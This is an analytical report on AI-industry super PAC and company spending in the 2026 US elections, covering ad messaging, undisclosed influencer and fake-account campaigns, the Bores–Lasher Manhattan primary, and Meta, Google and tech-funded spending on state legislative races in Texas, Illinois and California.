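A group's primary record is based on nominations, but only candidates who win in November get to vote on AI laws. Buckhout and Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, both lost the general election. Buckhout still counts as a success for Leading the Future, and Marques as one for Public First, which spent about $960,000 on his primary.

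## What the advertisements and online campaigns said

The Tech Oversight Project, which has made the widest count of ads bought by AI groups in the 2026 elections, found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, Jenkins reported. The project opened an online library of the ads in June, and by August the library held more than 175 ads for federal and state candidates.

The count leaves out some digital ads, according to a notice on the library's web page, the Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026). It also measures the number of ads rather than the money spent on them. Ads that named AI may account for a much larger share of the money than of the ads, because both sides ran ads about AI in the expensive Manhattan race. The pattern is well supported outside Manhattan. Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, found in June that both networks had mostly avoided mentioning AI, and The Texas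 Tribune (2026) found the same of most AI-funded ads in Texas.

### What the ads talked about instead

All four ads in the table supported candidates in primaries. The Gober figure is the cost of airing that one ad, and the other figures are the totals the network had spent on each candidate.

| Candidate | Network | Message | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R), Texas | Leading the Future | A "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" who backs technology investment to "defeat China" | $372,000 |
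| Jessica Steinmann (R), Texas | Leading the Future | Will support police, make life more affordable and "promote and advance American innovation" | $511,000 |
| Val Hoyle (D), Oregon | Leading the Future | "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs" | About $292,000 |
| Celeste Maloy (R), Utah | Public First | Trump said she "will never let you down" | Over $950,000 |

The two Texas ads come closest to addressing AI policy. Both draw on Leading the Future's case for lighter AI rules, but only viewers who already knew that case would have recognized it in a promise to "advance American innovation." The Hoyle and Maloy ads could have come from almost any group that supported those candidates.

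The simplest explanation is that the groups advertised on whatever moved voters in each district. An ad about AI policy has to persuade people that the subject matters and that the candidate is right about it, while an ad about Trump's endorsement only has to remind Republican primary voters of something they already care about. Erika Franklin Fowler of the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, said that even Republican candidates without Trump's endorsement were racing to associate themselves with him.

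Leading the Future had another reason to keep AI out of its ads. The Texas Tribune linked the omission to public distrust of AI and data centers. An ad praising a candidate's plan for light AI regulation could have lost that candidate votes.

This second reason doesn't explain Public First's ads, since stricter rules were popular. The Utah primary suggests why the network might still have avoided the subject. Residents were arguing over a huge data center proposed for Box Elder County, near the Great Salt Lake, but Maloy and her opponent, Phil Lyman, had both expressed concern about how its backers had developed it and called for more transparency. Trump's praise distinguished the two candidates more than an ad on the subject would have.

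None of this reduces the goodwill a sponsor can earn, because the candidate knows who paid, as in the crypto campaign of 2024.

### Whether voters could tell who was paying

One objection is that voters couldn't tell what the sponsor wanted. An ad names only the committee that paid for it, and names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy don't mention AI. This matters most when the outside group runs much of the advertising, and Wieder found races in which AI groups outspent the candidates they backed.

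The groups say they choose candidates for their work on AI, whatever the ads are about. Public First told Wieder that it backed Maloy because she was "someone who's worked the issue" and had shown leadership among Republicans in Congress. Lyman suspected a more ordinary motive, because Chris Stewart, who co-founded the group, had held Maloy's seat before her. Leading the Future announces many of its endorsements, and its co-leader Zac Moffatt has said publicly that it is proud to champion legislators who take up AI policy.

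This is a fair reply to the charge that the groups hide their purpose from everyone, since reporters, rival campaigns and the candidates could all find it out. It is a much weaker reply for people watching an ad about drug companies, because few of them would look up the committee behind it. They can judge whether Hoyle stood up to those companies without knowing the sponsor, but they won't know to ask what she thinks about AI rules, or what the sponsor expects from her, unless they know that AI money is involved.

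The silence about AI is also a disadvantage for the sponsors, because a member of Congress who wins on Trump's endorsement can't plausibly claim that voters chose lighter or stricter AI rules.

### The ads that did name AI

Some ads outside Manhattan also took up AI policy. In Florida, Public First ran ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws as a reason to support him. Leading the Future had pledged $5 million to support Donalds, although it wanted the federal government to set AI policy.

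Leading the Future was most open about its aims in ads that didn't involve a candidate. In 2025 the super PAC and its nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Build American AI then ran online ads asking people to submit their contact details to help the country "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to estimate that these ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by early March and received 10 million to 12 million views.

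The nonprofit described the more than 500,000 people on its list as "grassroots" supporters. If nearly all of them came through the ads, each name cost a little over a dollar. The people on the list are probably real, but submitting an email address is weak evidence that someone opposes state AI laws. Some of the ads made the group sound as if it wanted more regulation. One said "Congress must act now," while the letter supporters could send to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations."

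Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware," a product that exists mainly in its publicity. Transformer noted that his own group presented itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion. The list could still be useful in Washington. In the crypto campaign, a similar operation called Stand With Crypto let the industry present its demands as those of ordinary voters.

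Leading the Future's messaging became more favorable to state laws as the year went on. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois safety law, but only after legislators had passed it and OpenAI had endorsed it. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act around the same time, despite its campaign against the law's author, Alex Bores. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* connects the change to OpenAI's shift toward accepting state rules as a model for federal ones. The network gave up little by endorsing the bills, since both had already passed, but doing so made it harder to keep objecting to a patchwork of state laws.

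By September, some candidates preferred to avoid the subject of data centers in their campaigns. The Republican committee that works to elect senators called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" in an internal memo about Ohio, according to MPR News (2026). The committee warned the tech industry that a defeat for Senator Jon Husted would make politicians across the country wary of data centers. Husted had championed them as lieutenant governor. He was now sponsoring a bill to protect customers from higher electricity rates, and he ran no ads about data centers.

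### The automated news site

Build American AI and its contractors also used channels where the audience was even less likely to recognize a political campaign. The first of three episodes began in April 2026, when a purported reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, to request a written interview for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software.

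Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies. He put all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three as human-written.

Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code and editing records are also strong evidence that software wrote most of the site, which advertised "independent reporting." The code contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" could ask. The editing records, which the site exposed, show that someone typically published an article ten seconds after resolving the last problem raised by the automated reviewer, and that 42 articles were published while the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision."

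The evidence that Leading the Future paid for the site was much weaker. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, who runs a Republican public relations firm, had written or shared two of them. His firm listed Targeted Victory, the company Moffatt founded, as a client. Futurism described these connections as "not a smoking gun." Only around 15% of the articles, or about 14, were about AI. Many of the others promoted drug makers, crypto companies or Republican Senate candidates, so the site looks more like the work of a public relations firm with many clients than something built for one super PAC.

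In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future said that it had not known about the site, that a contractor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge," and that it had ended the contractor's engagement. So someone working for the network probably did use the site, but the statement doesn't support Johnston's larger suggestion that the network funded the whole operation. The site probably had little influence anyway, since hardly anyone linked to it.

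### Paid influencers

In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to talk about China and AI. SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, had invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. Excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) describe deals of $5,000 for a TikTok video.

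Build American AI supplied sample lines, including one in which the speaker says she has just learned that China might get her children's personal data and take American jobs if it wins the AI race. It ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" According to a briefing document, the existing campaign was aimed at left-leaning lifestyle and family audiences, and the group now also wanted political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers.

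In early April, two mothers with large followings posted videos about the importance of building AI in America. One of them, Uche Madson, had 412,000 followers on Instagram. Both labeled their posts as ads but didn't name their sponsor, Build American AI. Their viewers learned even less about the sponsor than viewers of the Gober ad, which had to name American Mission. The script also disguised a lobbying message as something a parent had just found out.

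Lorenz's evidence for the offers and the script is strong, but it is weaker on scale because a price per video doesn't show how many videos the group bought. In response, OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not funded or supported them. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who had helped set up Leading the Future, told another outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics."

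### The false accounts

In June, Lorenz and the Midas Project connected Build American AI to anonymous accounts on X that posed as people on opposite sides of the AI debate. One, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who worry about AI, and another, "John Doomer," pretended to be one of them.

The second account was the more serious deception, because it made critics of AI look dangerous. It claimed that AI would bring an apocalypse within a year and called AI's supporters "organic drone[s]." One post replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911." The post appeared two weeks before an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though the timing doesn't show that the two were connected. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language from AI's critics for the attacks on Altman's property.

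Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor had run several of the accounts, but said they were not a core part of its strategy. That leaves open whether anyone at the nonprofit approved the posts. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the accounts' content spread almost entirely through the network's own circle, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto. If so, Vlasto had seen at least some of the posts, though he may not have known who was writing them.

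The network had now blamed a contractor twice in two months. That explanation could be true, since political groups often hire firms that hire other firms. But the agency behind the influencer campaign had told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, which suggests that the network's leaders sometimes supervised this kind of work directly.

The network's staff also disagreed with its official account of who was in charge. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders and later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say." OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had given any money. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. If he was right, they were also responsible for deciding how closely to supervise the contractors.

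## The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

Groups with ties to the AI industry spent about $27 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, more than on any other race in 2026. Almost all of it went to attacking or supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. On 23 June Bores lost by 4,303 votes to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law, and neither AI network had spent heavily to elect him.

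### The candidates

The district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report. Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, announced in September 2025 that he would retire after more than three decades in the House. He had won 80.6% of the vote in 2024, so the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly take the seat. Only registered Democrats could vote in the primary.

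Eight candidates ran. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* names four who led in polls, fundraising and local news coverage:

- **Alex Bores**, 35, had represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and once worked for the data company Palantir.
- **Micah Lasher**, 44, was a first-term assemblyman from the Upper West Side and a former aide to Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, and Governor Kathy Hochul also supported him.
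- **Jack Schlossberg**, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had a large social media following and argued that he could win back young voters.
- **George Conway**, a lawyer and former Republican, promised to serve a single term and spend it trying to impeach President Trump.

The candidates disagreed about very little. When a New Yorker writer asked Bores how his policies differed from Lasher's, he couldn't name any disagreement. Bores differed from the others mainly in how much he talked about AI. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called AI regulation the "central pillar" of his campaign, and a writer for The Nation (2026) found his AI plan much more comprehensive than anything most members of Congress had produced.

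### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores entered the race in October 2025, and by late November Leading the Future had made him its first target. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

That explains why the group disliked the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, but not why it attacked only him. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* pointed out. If Leading the Future had mainly wanted to keep supporters of state AI rules out of Congress, it would have had reason to oppose Lasher too. Toward the end of the campaign, the group endorsed the RAISE Act while its Democratic arm was still buying ads against Bores.

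More likely, the group wanted to make an example of the law's author. Molly White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI regulation, and that the super PACs on both sides were trying to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the message was that a politician who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect to become a target (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

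The choice of district fits this explanation. Television ads in New York reach millions of people who live outside the district, which makes them an expensive way to win a House primary, but they also reach a lot of politicians and journalists. The timing also fits, since Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act when the group targeted Bores. She weakened the bill before signing it in December. However, many others had lobbied her to do so, and no public evidence connects her changes to the group's threat against Bores.

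### Who spent what, and when

By 19 February, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, was then entering the race with $450,000 to support him. In mid-April, Axios put its spending on Bores at nearly $470,000, little more than it had started with.

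Other groups joined in the spring. The largest was You Can Push Back, a super PAC that Chris Larsen founded to help Bores. Larsen co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple and is an investor in Anthropic. By early June his group had spent $1.9 million, and DREAM NYC, another pro-Bores super PAC, had spent about $580,000, according to Transformer.

The table shows the spending by all AI-linked groups at three points.

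| As of | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Brown and colleagues |
| After the vote | $8 million | $19 million | Rogelberg |

Both sides spent most of their money in the last few weeks. Entries in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* show that Think Big bought about $1.4 million of advertising against Bores from 28 May to 2 June, about two-thirds of it on television. Jobs and Democracy spent even later. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed with the FEC on 10 June, put its total for the race at $3.90 million. Jobs and Democracy ultimately spent at least $13 million, so about 70% or more of its money went out in the final two weeks. The four large gifts from Anthropic employees to the network's lead super PAC came in the same week as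 the filing.

Totals published after the vote range from $21.3 million to $27.41 million. Sledge's total is the lowest because he counted only the two main networks. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives the highest, with $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him.

Most of the $6.1 million difference between the Sledge and AInauten figures comes from smaller groups. Larsen's $3.5 million pledge, DREAM NYC's spending through early June and two ad purchases by the Guardrails Alliance total about $4.4 million, which leaves $1.7 million unexplained.

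The rest may be double counting. Subtracting Think Big's $8.15 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy, but Birnbaum and Allison reported that it had spent over $15 million. In mid-June Citation Needed listed six digital ad purchases by Jobs and Democracy for exactly $294,142 each. If the committee made one purchase and reported it six times, a tracker that added up every entry would be about $1.5 million too high. But the committee could have made six purchases of the same size. According to Transformer, its regular reports show total payments of $20.07 million through September, which is consistent with either figure. The AI groups' true total is probably between $26 million and $27 million.

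These figures exclude the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg contributed to help Lasher. Birnbaum and Allison's article disclosed the contribution and that Bloomberg founded the company that published the article. His contribution was larger than everything Think Big spent against Bores, and it came earlier than most of the AI money. When AI groups had spent about $2.4 million against Bores and $1.2 million for him, Bloomberg's super PAC had already spent about $4.3 million for Lasher, according to AI Directory, a site that summarizes other outlets' reporting.

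If the super PAC spent all $10 million, Lasher had about $18 million in outside money working in his favor and Bores had between $17.6 million and $19.3 million. Lasher benefited both from Bloomberg's money and from the attacks on Bores, because he was Bores's closest rival. Comparing only the AI groups would give the misleading impression that Bores had more than twice as much outside help as his opponents. By 3 June, Bores's own campaign had raised $3.7 million and Lasher's had raised $2.6 million.

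### What the ads said

Leading the Future mostly avoided AI in its ads elsewhere, but it attacked the RAISE Act in one of its early Manhattan ads. The group warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," Michigan Public reported. This was its real complaint, but a weak pitch to Manhattan Democrats, most of whom had no reason to worry about AI developers' legal costs.

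The network's ads about Bores's past employer, Palantir, were more likely to hurt him. They tied him to the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, where his projects included helping the Justice Department investigate pharmacies that overprescribed opioids. He says he quit because the company renewed its ICE contract. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which Bores disputed.

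Bores's work at Palantir was a fair subject for voters to ask about, but a strange one for Leading the Future to raise. The group was telling Democrats to distrust him for having worked there, even though one of its own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. The network's case for a national AI standard has nothing to do with immigration, so the group most likely chose the subject because Democratic voters disliked ICE.

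Bores's supporters did something similar. Jobs and Democracy presented Leading the Future's attacks as proof that he would crack down on corporate power. Larsen's group ran ads that blamed AI for "giant data centers, draining our water supply, relentless noise" and for wiping out millions of jobs, according to Birnbaum and Allison. These are common complaints about AI, but the RAISE Act deals with catastrophic risks and wouldn't have reduced data center noise. Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic, which needs data centers itself.

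By mid-June, Jobs and Democracy was buying newspaper ads, digital billboards and a $3,330 billboard on a truck, in addition to television and digital ads, according to Citation Needed.

Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores, along with evidence suggesting they were connected to Larsen's group, according to The Verge Today (2026). The group declined to comment. The evidence is weaker than it is for Build American AI's false accounts, but if the connection is real, Larsen's group was also hiding a paid campaign from viewers.

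### How Bores used the attacks

Bores treated the attacks as free publicity from the start. In November 2025, soon after Leading the Future targeted him, he told WIRED that he thought the attacks had backfired. He later argued that a vote for one of his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI. This was unfair to Lasher, whose name was also on the RAISE Act.

A week before the primary, Bores (2026) published an article in The Nation headlined *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. The next day, the Associated Press put the spending at $7.6 million. The headline also omitted that AI-linked groups had been spending more for Bores than against him since at least early June.

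The attention helped him raise money far from Manhattan. By February most of the contributions to his campaign had come from outside New York City, and only 12% from inside the district. In early June Transformer listed contributions from employees in the industry he wanted to regulate, including $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google, $57,500 from OpenAI, $23,000 from Microsoft and $16,250 from Meta. Together these came to about a tenth of what he had raised. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the effort to defeat him.

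The money also made Bores easier to attack. Fortune (2026) described him as the main target in the 4 June debate, when industry groups were spending both for and against him. Lasher and Schlossberg said Larsen's backing would make him a puppet of the crypto industry. Bores had campaigned against big tech money, and he found it hard to explain why so much of it was paying for his ads.

### The polls and the result

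Schlossberg led most of the winter polls, but by May he had fallen behind Bores and Lasher, who were close to tied. The table gives percentages from every public poll between February and the primary, followed by the result.

| Pollster and dates | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
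| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| Honan Strategy Group, 16–22 April | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 |
| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| Tavern Research, 11–15 May | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| Emerson College, 16–17 May | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
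| **Result, 23 June** | **34.9** | **38.9** | **10.9** | **6.1** |

All of these polls except Emerson's came from Democratic firms, and most had margins of error of four to six points. In late February, two polls taken within days of each other put Bores at 11% and 20%, so comparing polls from different firms can give the false impression of a surge.

Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. GQR found that Bores rose from 11% to 26% between early March and mid-May, while Lasher rose from 11% to 23%. Hart Research found that Bores gained two points between March and May and Lasher gained six. Both candidates gained support, although no AI company attacked Lasher.

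The last poll, by Emerson, ended five weeks before the vote and showed Lasher two points ahead of Bores, with 32% of voters undecided. AI groups spent well over half their money after that. Lasher won by four points. He gained about 17 points after the poll and Bores gained about 15, so they split the late deciders almost evenly.

In the final count, Lasher received 41,940 of the 107,890 votes and Bores received 37,637. Schlossberg got 11,719, the scientist Nina Schwalbe 7,819 and Conway 6,588. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, where Bores lives. Bores won areas with younger residents, including Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. The AI groups spent about $250 per vote cast.

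### Did Leading the Future beat Bores?

The group set out to keep Bores out of Congress and spent about $8.2 million, and he lost narrowly. If 2,152 of his opponent's voters had chosen him instead, he would have won. It is quite possible that the ads about Palantir moved that many people, especially on the Upper East Side, where Bores did worse than expected. But with a margin that small, many other things, such as Nadler's endorsement, could equally have decided the race, and the polls ended too early to separate their effects.

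Leading the Future didn't claim credit for the defeat. Asked about it, co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode took this as a sign that the super PAC knew it wasn't responsible, but that reads too much into a short statement. A super PAC funded by AI investors had good reason not to boast about beating a Democrat in Manhattan, even if it believed its ads had worked.

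Another explanation is that Lasher was the stronger candidate and would have won without any AI money. He had the backing of the retiring congressman and the governor, a base on the Upper West Side, and $10 million from Bloomberg. Birnbaum and Allison called him the favorite, and so did Rogelberg, whose employer has no connection to Bloomberg. This is probably the best explanation of who won, but the polls didn't clearly favor him. Of the five taken in April and May, Bores led in three and Lasher in two. Lasher's advantages also don't explain how Bores, a second-term assemblyman, came within four points of him.

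Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against the group's attacks had "elevated" him to within a few thousand votes of winning. No public poll in the list above dates from before the group's involvement, so Bores's starting point is hard to check. But he was still at 9% in early February, more than two months after the group had named him as a target, so any backlash among voters was slow to appear in the polling.

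The attacks clearly brought in money for Bores. Jobs and Democracy built its ads around them, Larsen entered the race as a counterweight to them, and people across the country sent Bores contributions. This makes it impossible to say how much of his rise came from voters who resented the attacks and how much from the $17.6 million or more that his supporters spent. He also had endorsements that didn't depend on AI, from the state AFL-CIO, the city's teachers' union, the large public employees' union District Council 37, and Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades. With those endorsements, he could have become a serious contender in the eight-way race even if Leading the Future had ignored him.

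The industry gained close to nothing from the seat itself. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, but Lasher co-sponsored it. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Lasher may be less useful to the law's supporters than Bores, who knows the technical side better and had made AI his main subject, but he is unlikely to vote very differently.

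Because the two men agreed, the primary was also a poor test of whether voters wanted stricter AI rules. A Democrat who cared a lot about AI safety could reasonably have voted for either of them. The result shows neither that Manhattan rejected Bores's position nor that voters cared enough about the issue to base their vote on it.

Public First achieved less with its money than its rival did. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." It spent more than half of its federal election money on that goal and failed. It showed other legislators that if the industry attacked them for writing a safety law, someone might spend even more to defend them. But Kovacevich found it hard to foresee another fight like this one, so the next state legislator who writes such a law can't count on that much help.

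## Spending on state and local elections

Bores was running for Congress but became a target because of a state law. States have written most of the country's AI rules so far, and some companies spent money directly on the elections of state lawmakers. Meta set aside $65 million for state races in 2026, then took back $25 million before the election. In California, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google spent $17 million on legislative races. Nearly all the candidates favored by the state's new tech-funded groups won.

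### Why companies cared about the states

When Meta launched its multistate committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, it pointed to more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, according to CIO Dive. That number overstates the burden, since most bills never become law. But Congress had passed nothing comparable, so companies were most likely to face new rules from the states. *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, who thought the companies wanted to stop limits early because "once something gets through, it's hard to reverse it."

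Birnbaum and Allison wrote that AI companies were also spending on local races because local officials often decide on data center permits. Their example, though, was a Texas Senate race, and Texas shows why a company might care more about the legislature than about a county board. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in March, when Brazoria County commissioners were about to reject a tax break for a proposed data center, the county's top official, Matt Sebesta, warned residents that counties had almost no other way to stop one. Cities have more power to block them. The San Marcos council, for example, voted 5–2 against rezoning land for a $1.5 billion data center.

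The legislature could change this when it meets in January 2027. Representative Cody Vasut wants to let counties regulate large developments. Senator Paul Bettencourt wants statewide rules because the state's 254 counties could each adopt different ones, which is the patchwork argument applied to counties instead of states. Legislators will also review a sales tax exemption for data centers that is expected to cost Texas $3.2 billion over two years. A few million dollars spent on the campaigns of the legislators who will vote on it is small by comparison.

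### What federal records leave out

Texas has no limit on what an individual may give to a state candidate. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who sits on Tesla's board, gave Governor Greg Abbott $1 million in 2025. A congressional candidate would need 143 donors giving the $7,000 maximum to match that. Meta says it may give company money to state candidates where the law allows, which it can't do with federal candidates.

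Meta's two main state committees are Section 527 organizations, named after the part of the tax code that covers political organizations. Unlike political nonprofits, they generally have to disclose their donors. But a committee that works only on state races doesn't file regular reports with the FEC, so trackers built on FEC data miss its spending. White's *Election results* covers federal contests, and the $79 million total for AI super PACs includes none of Meta's spending on Texas legislative races. Money for state races usually appears in federal records only when a federal committee sends it, as Leading the Future did in Florida.

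State disclosure is not always worse. Meta's Republican committee in Texas reported receiving $1.365 million from the company in February alone, and its full name is "Forge the Future Project with Meta." Anyone who saw that name learned more about the donor than viewers of an ad by Jobs and Democracy did. Other Texas filings were vaguer. Elon Musk gave $500,000 from a trust to a fund supporting state Senate candidates. The fund gave two candidates $50,000 each and spent another $373,000 on ads, polling and other costs without disclosing whether any of it was for particular candidates.

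AI industry spending on state races is hard to track because the records are scattered among state agencies. Jenkins reported that the Tech Oversight Project had counted more than $20 million in AI money for these races by mid-August, mostly from Meta and Google.

### Meta's money in Texas and Illinois

Meta divided its $65 million among four super PACs. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, states that the American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and returned $22 million in July and August. Meta's California committee received $20 million and returned $3 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them. The refunds left Meta with at most $40 million to spend through these groups, so any total that counts the full $65 million is too high.

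In Texas, where Republicans control the legislature, Forge the Future supported only Republicans. Waltens, writing for the conservative site Texas Scorecard, used state filings to list the group's spending before the 3 March primary.

| Candidate | Office sought | Spent in support |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | $174,000 |
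| Brett Ligon | State Senate | $152,000 |
| Eight incumbents | State House | About $215,000 in all |

The filings show that Meta's committee spent about $735,000 on candidates for the Texas legislature, although Birnbaum and Allison wrote that it spent over $1.3 million on legislative races there. About 40% of the committee's candidate spending went to Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

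Hancock lost. Ten of the 11 legislative candidates won their primaries, Lee reported, and the other faced a special election in May. Meta's committee therefore backed the winner in 10 of the 11 races decided in March (91%), but at most 60% of its money went to winners. Eight of the 11 legislative candidates were House members seeking reelection, so the committee's record, like Leading the Future's in congressional primaries, is weak evidence of the money's effect.

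Some of the candidates were also less friendly to data centers than Meta might have hoped. Its committee spent between $27,000 and $30,000 on Representative Helen Kerwin. In March, she wrote to Abbott asking for an "IMMEDIATE PAUSE" on large new data centers. She later said she didn't oppose data centers and wanted time to study their effects on water and the power grid.

Meta also targeted Illinois, according to Jenkins. The legislators elected there in November take office in January 2027, after the state's AI safety law takes effect, so they could amend the law but would be too late to stop it.

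### David Cook and Rena Schroeder

Meta backed David Cook, a state representative, in the primary for an open Texas Senate seat. One of his opponents was Schroeder, a lifelong Republican with a ranch in central Texas. OpenAI was building a huge data center south of her property, and she began her campaign by calling for an end to data center construction. She learned of Meta's support for Cook a few weeks later. Cook easily won the primary.

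Schroeder told Birnbaum and Allison that "Texas was sold to the highest bidder," and she believed Meta's money had made it impossible for her to win. Their account omits that Cook had publicly rejected the money. On 26 February, five days before the primary, he criticized Meta for trying to build where residents strongly objected. His lawyer wrote to the company demanding that it stop contacting voters on his behalf. The letter said Cook had never spoken to anyone at the super PAC and "does not want any help," according to The Texas Tribune.

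Cook could do little to stop Meta's spending, since independent spending doesn't need a candidate's consent. It may even have helped him both with voters who heard Meta's case for him and with those who heard him reject Meta.

The $174,000 probably didn't decide the race. Cook already held office and won by a comfortable margin, while Schroeder was a newcomer. Cook was also a poor choice if Meta wanted a senator who would leave data centers alone. He agreed with Trump that data centers were "critical to national security," but supported letting counties pass moratoriums on building them. He promised a bill to give counties "reasonable authority" over the sites and to protect water supplies and electricity customers.

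Schroeder doesn't trust him to stand up to the industry. In late March she proposed a data center ban at a local Republican meeting, where others shouted at her and insisted on asking for regulation instead. She left the party and now calls herself an independent. She hopes to run again.

### California

Meta and Google spent on Democrats in California because the party dominates the state's legislature. Their joint committee, California Leads, had about $10 million in funding in January and had spent $17 million by November. Grow California, a separate group funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the two groups accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races, in a record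 year. That implies a total of about $137 million.

Both groups backed moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, many of whom had union support. At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that the tech groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts.

The clearest case is Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April, her campaign's polling put her well ahead of the next Democrat, Mark Pulido, a city councilmember. Over the next eight weeks, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000, and two local gambling businesses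 spent $500,000 to help Briceño. Pulido got through the June primary and won the seat in November.

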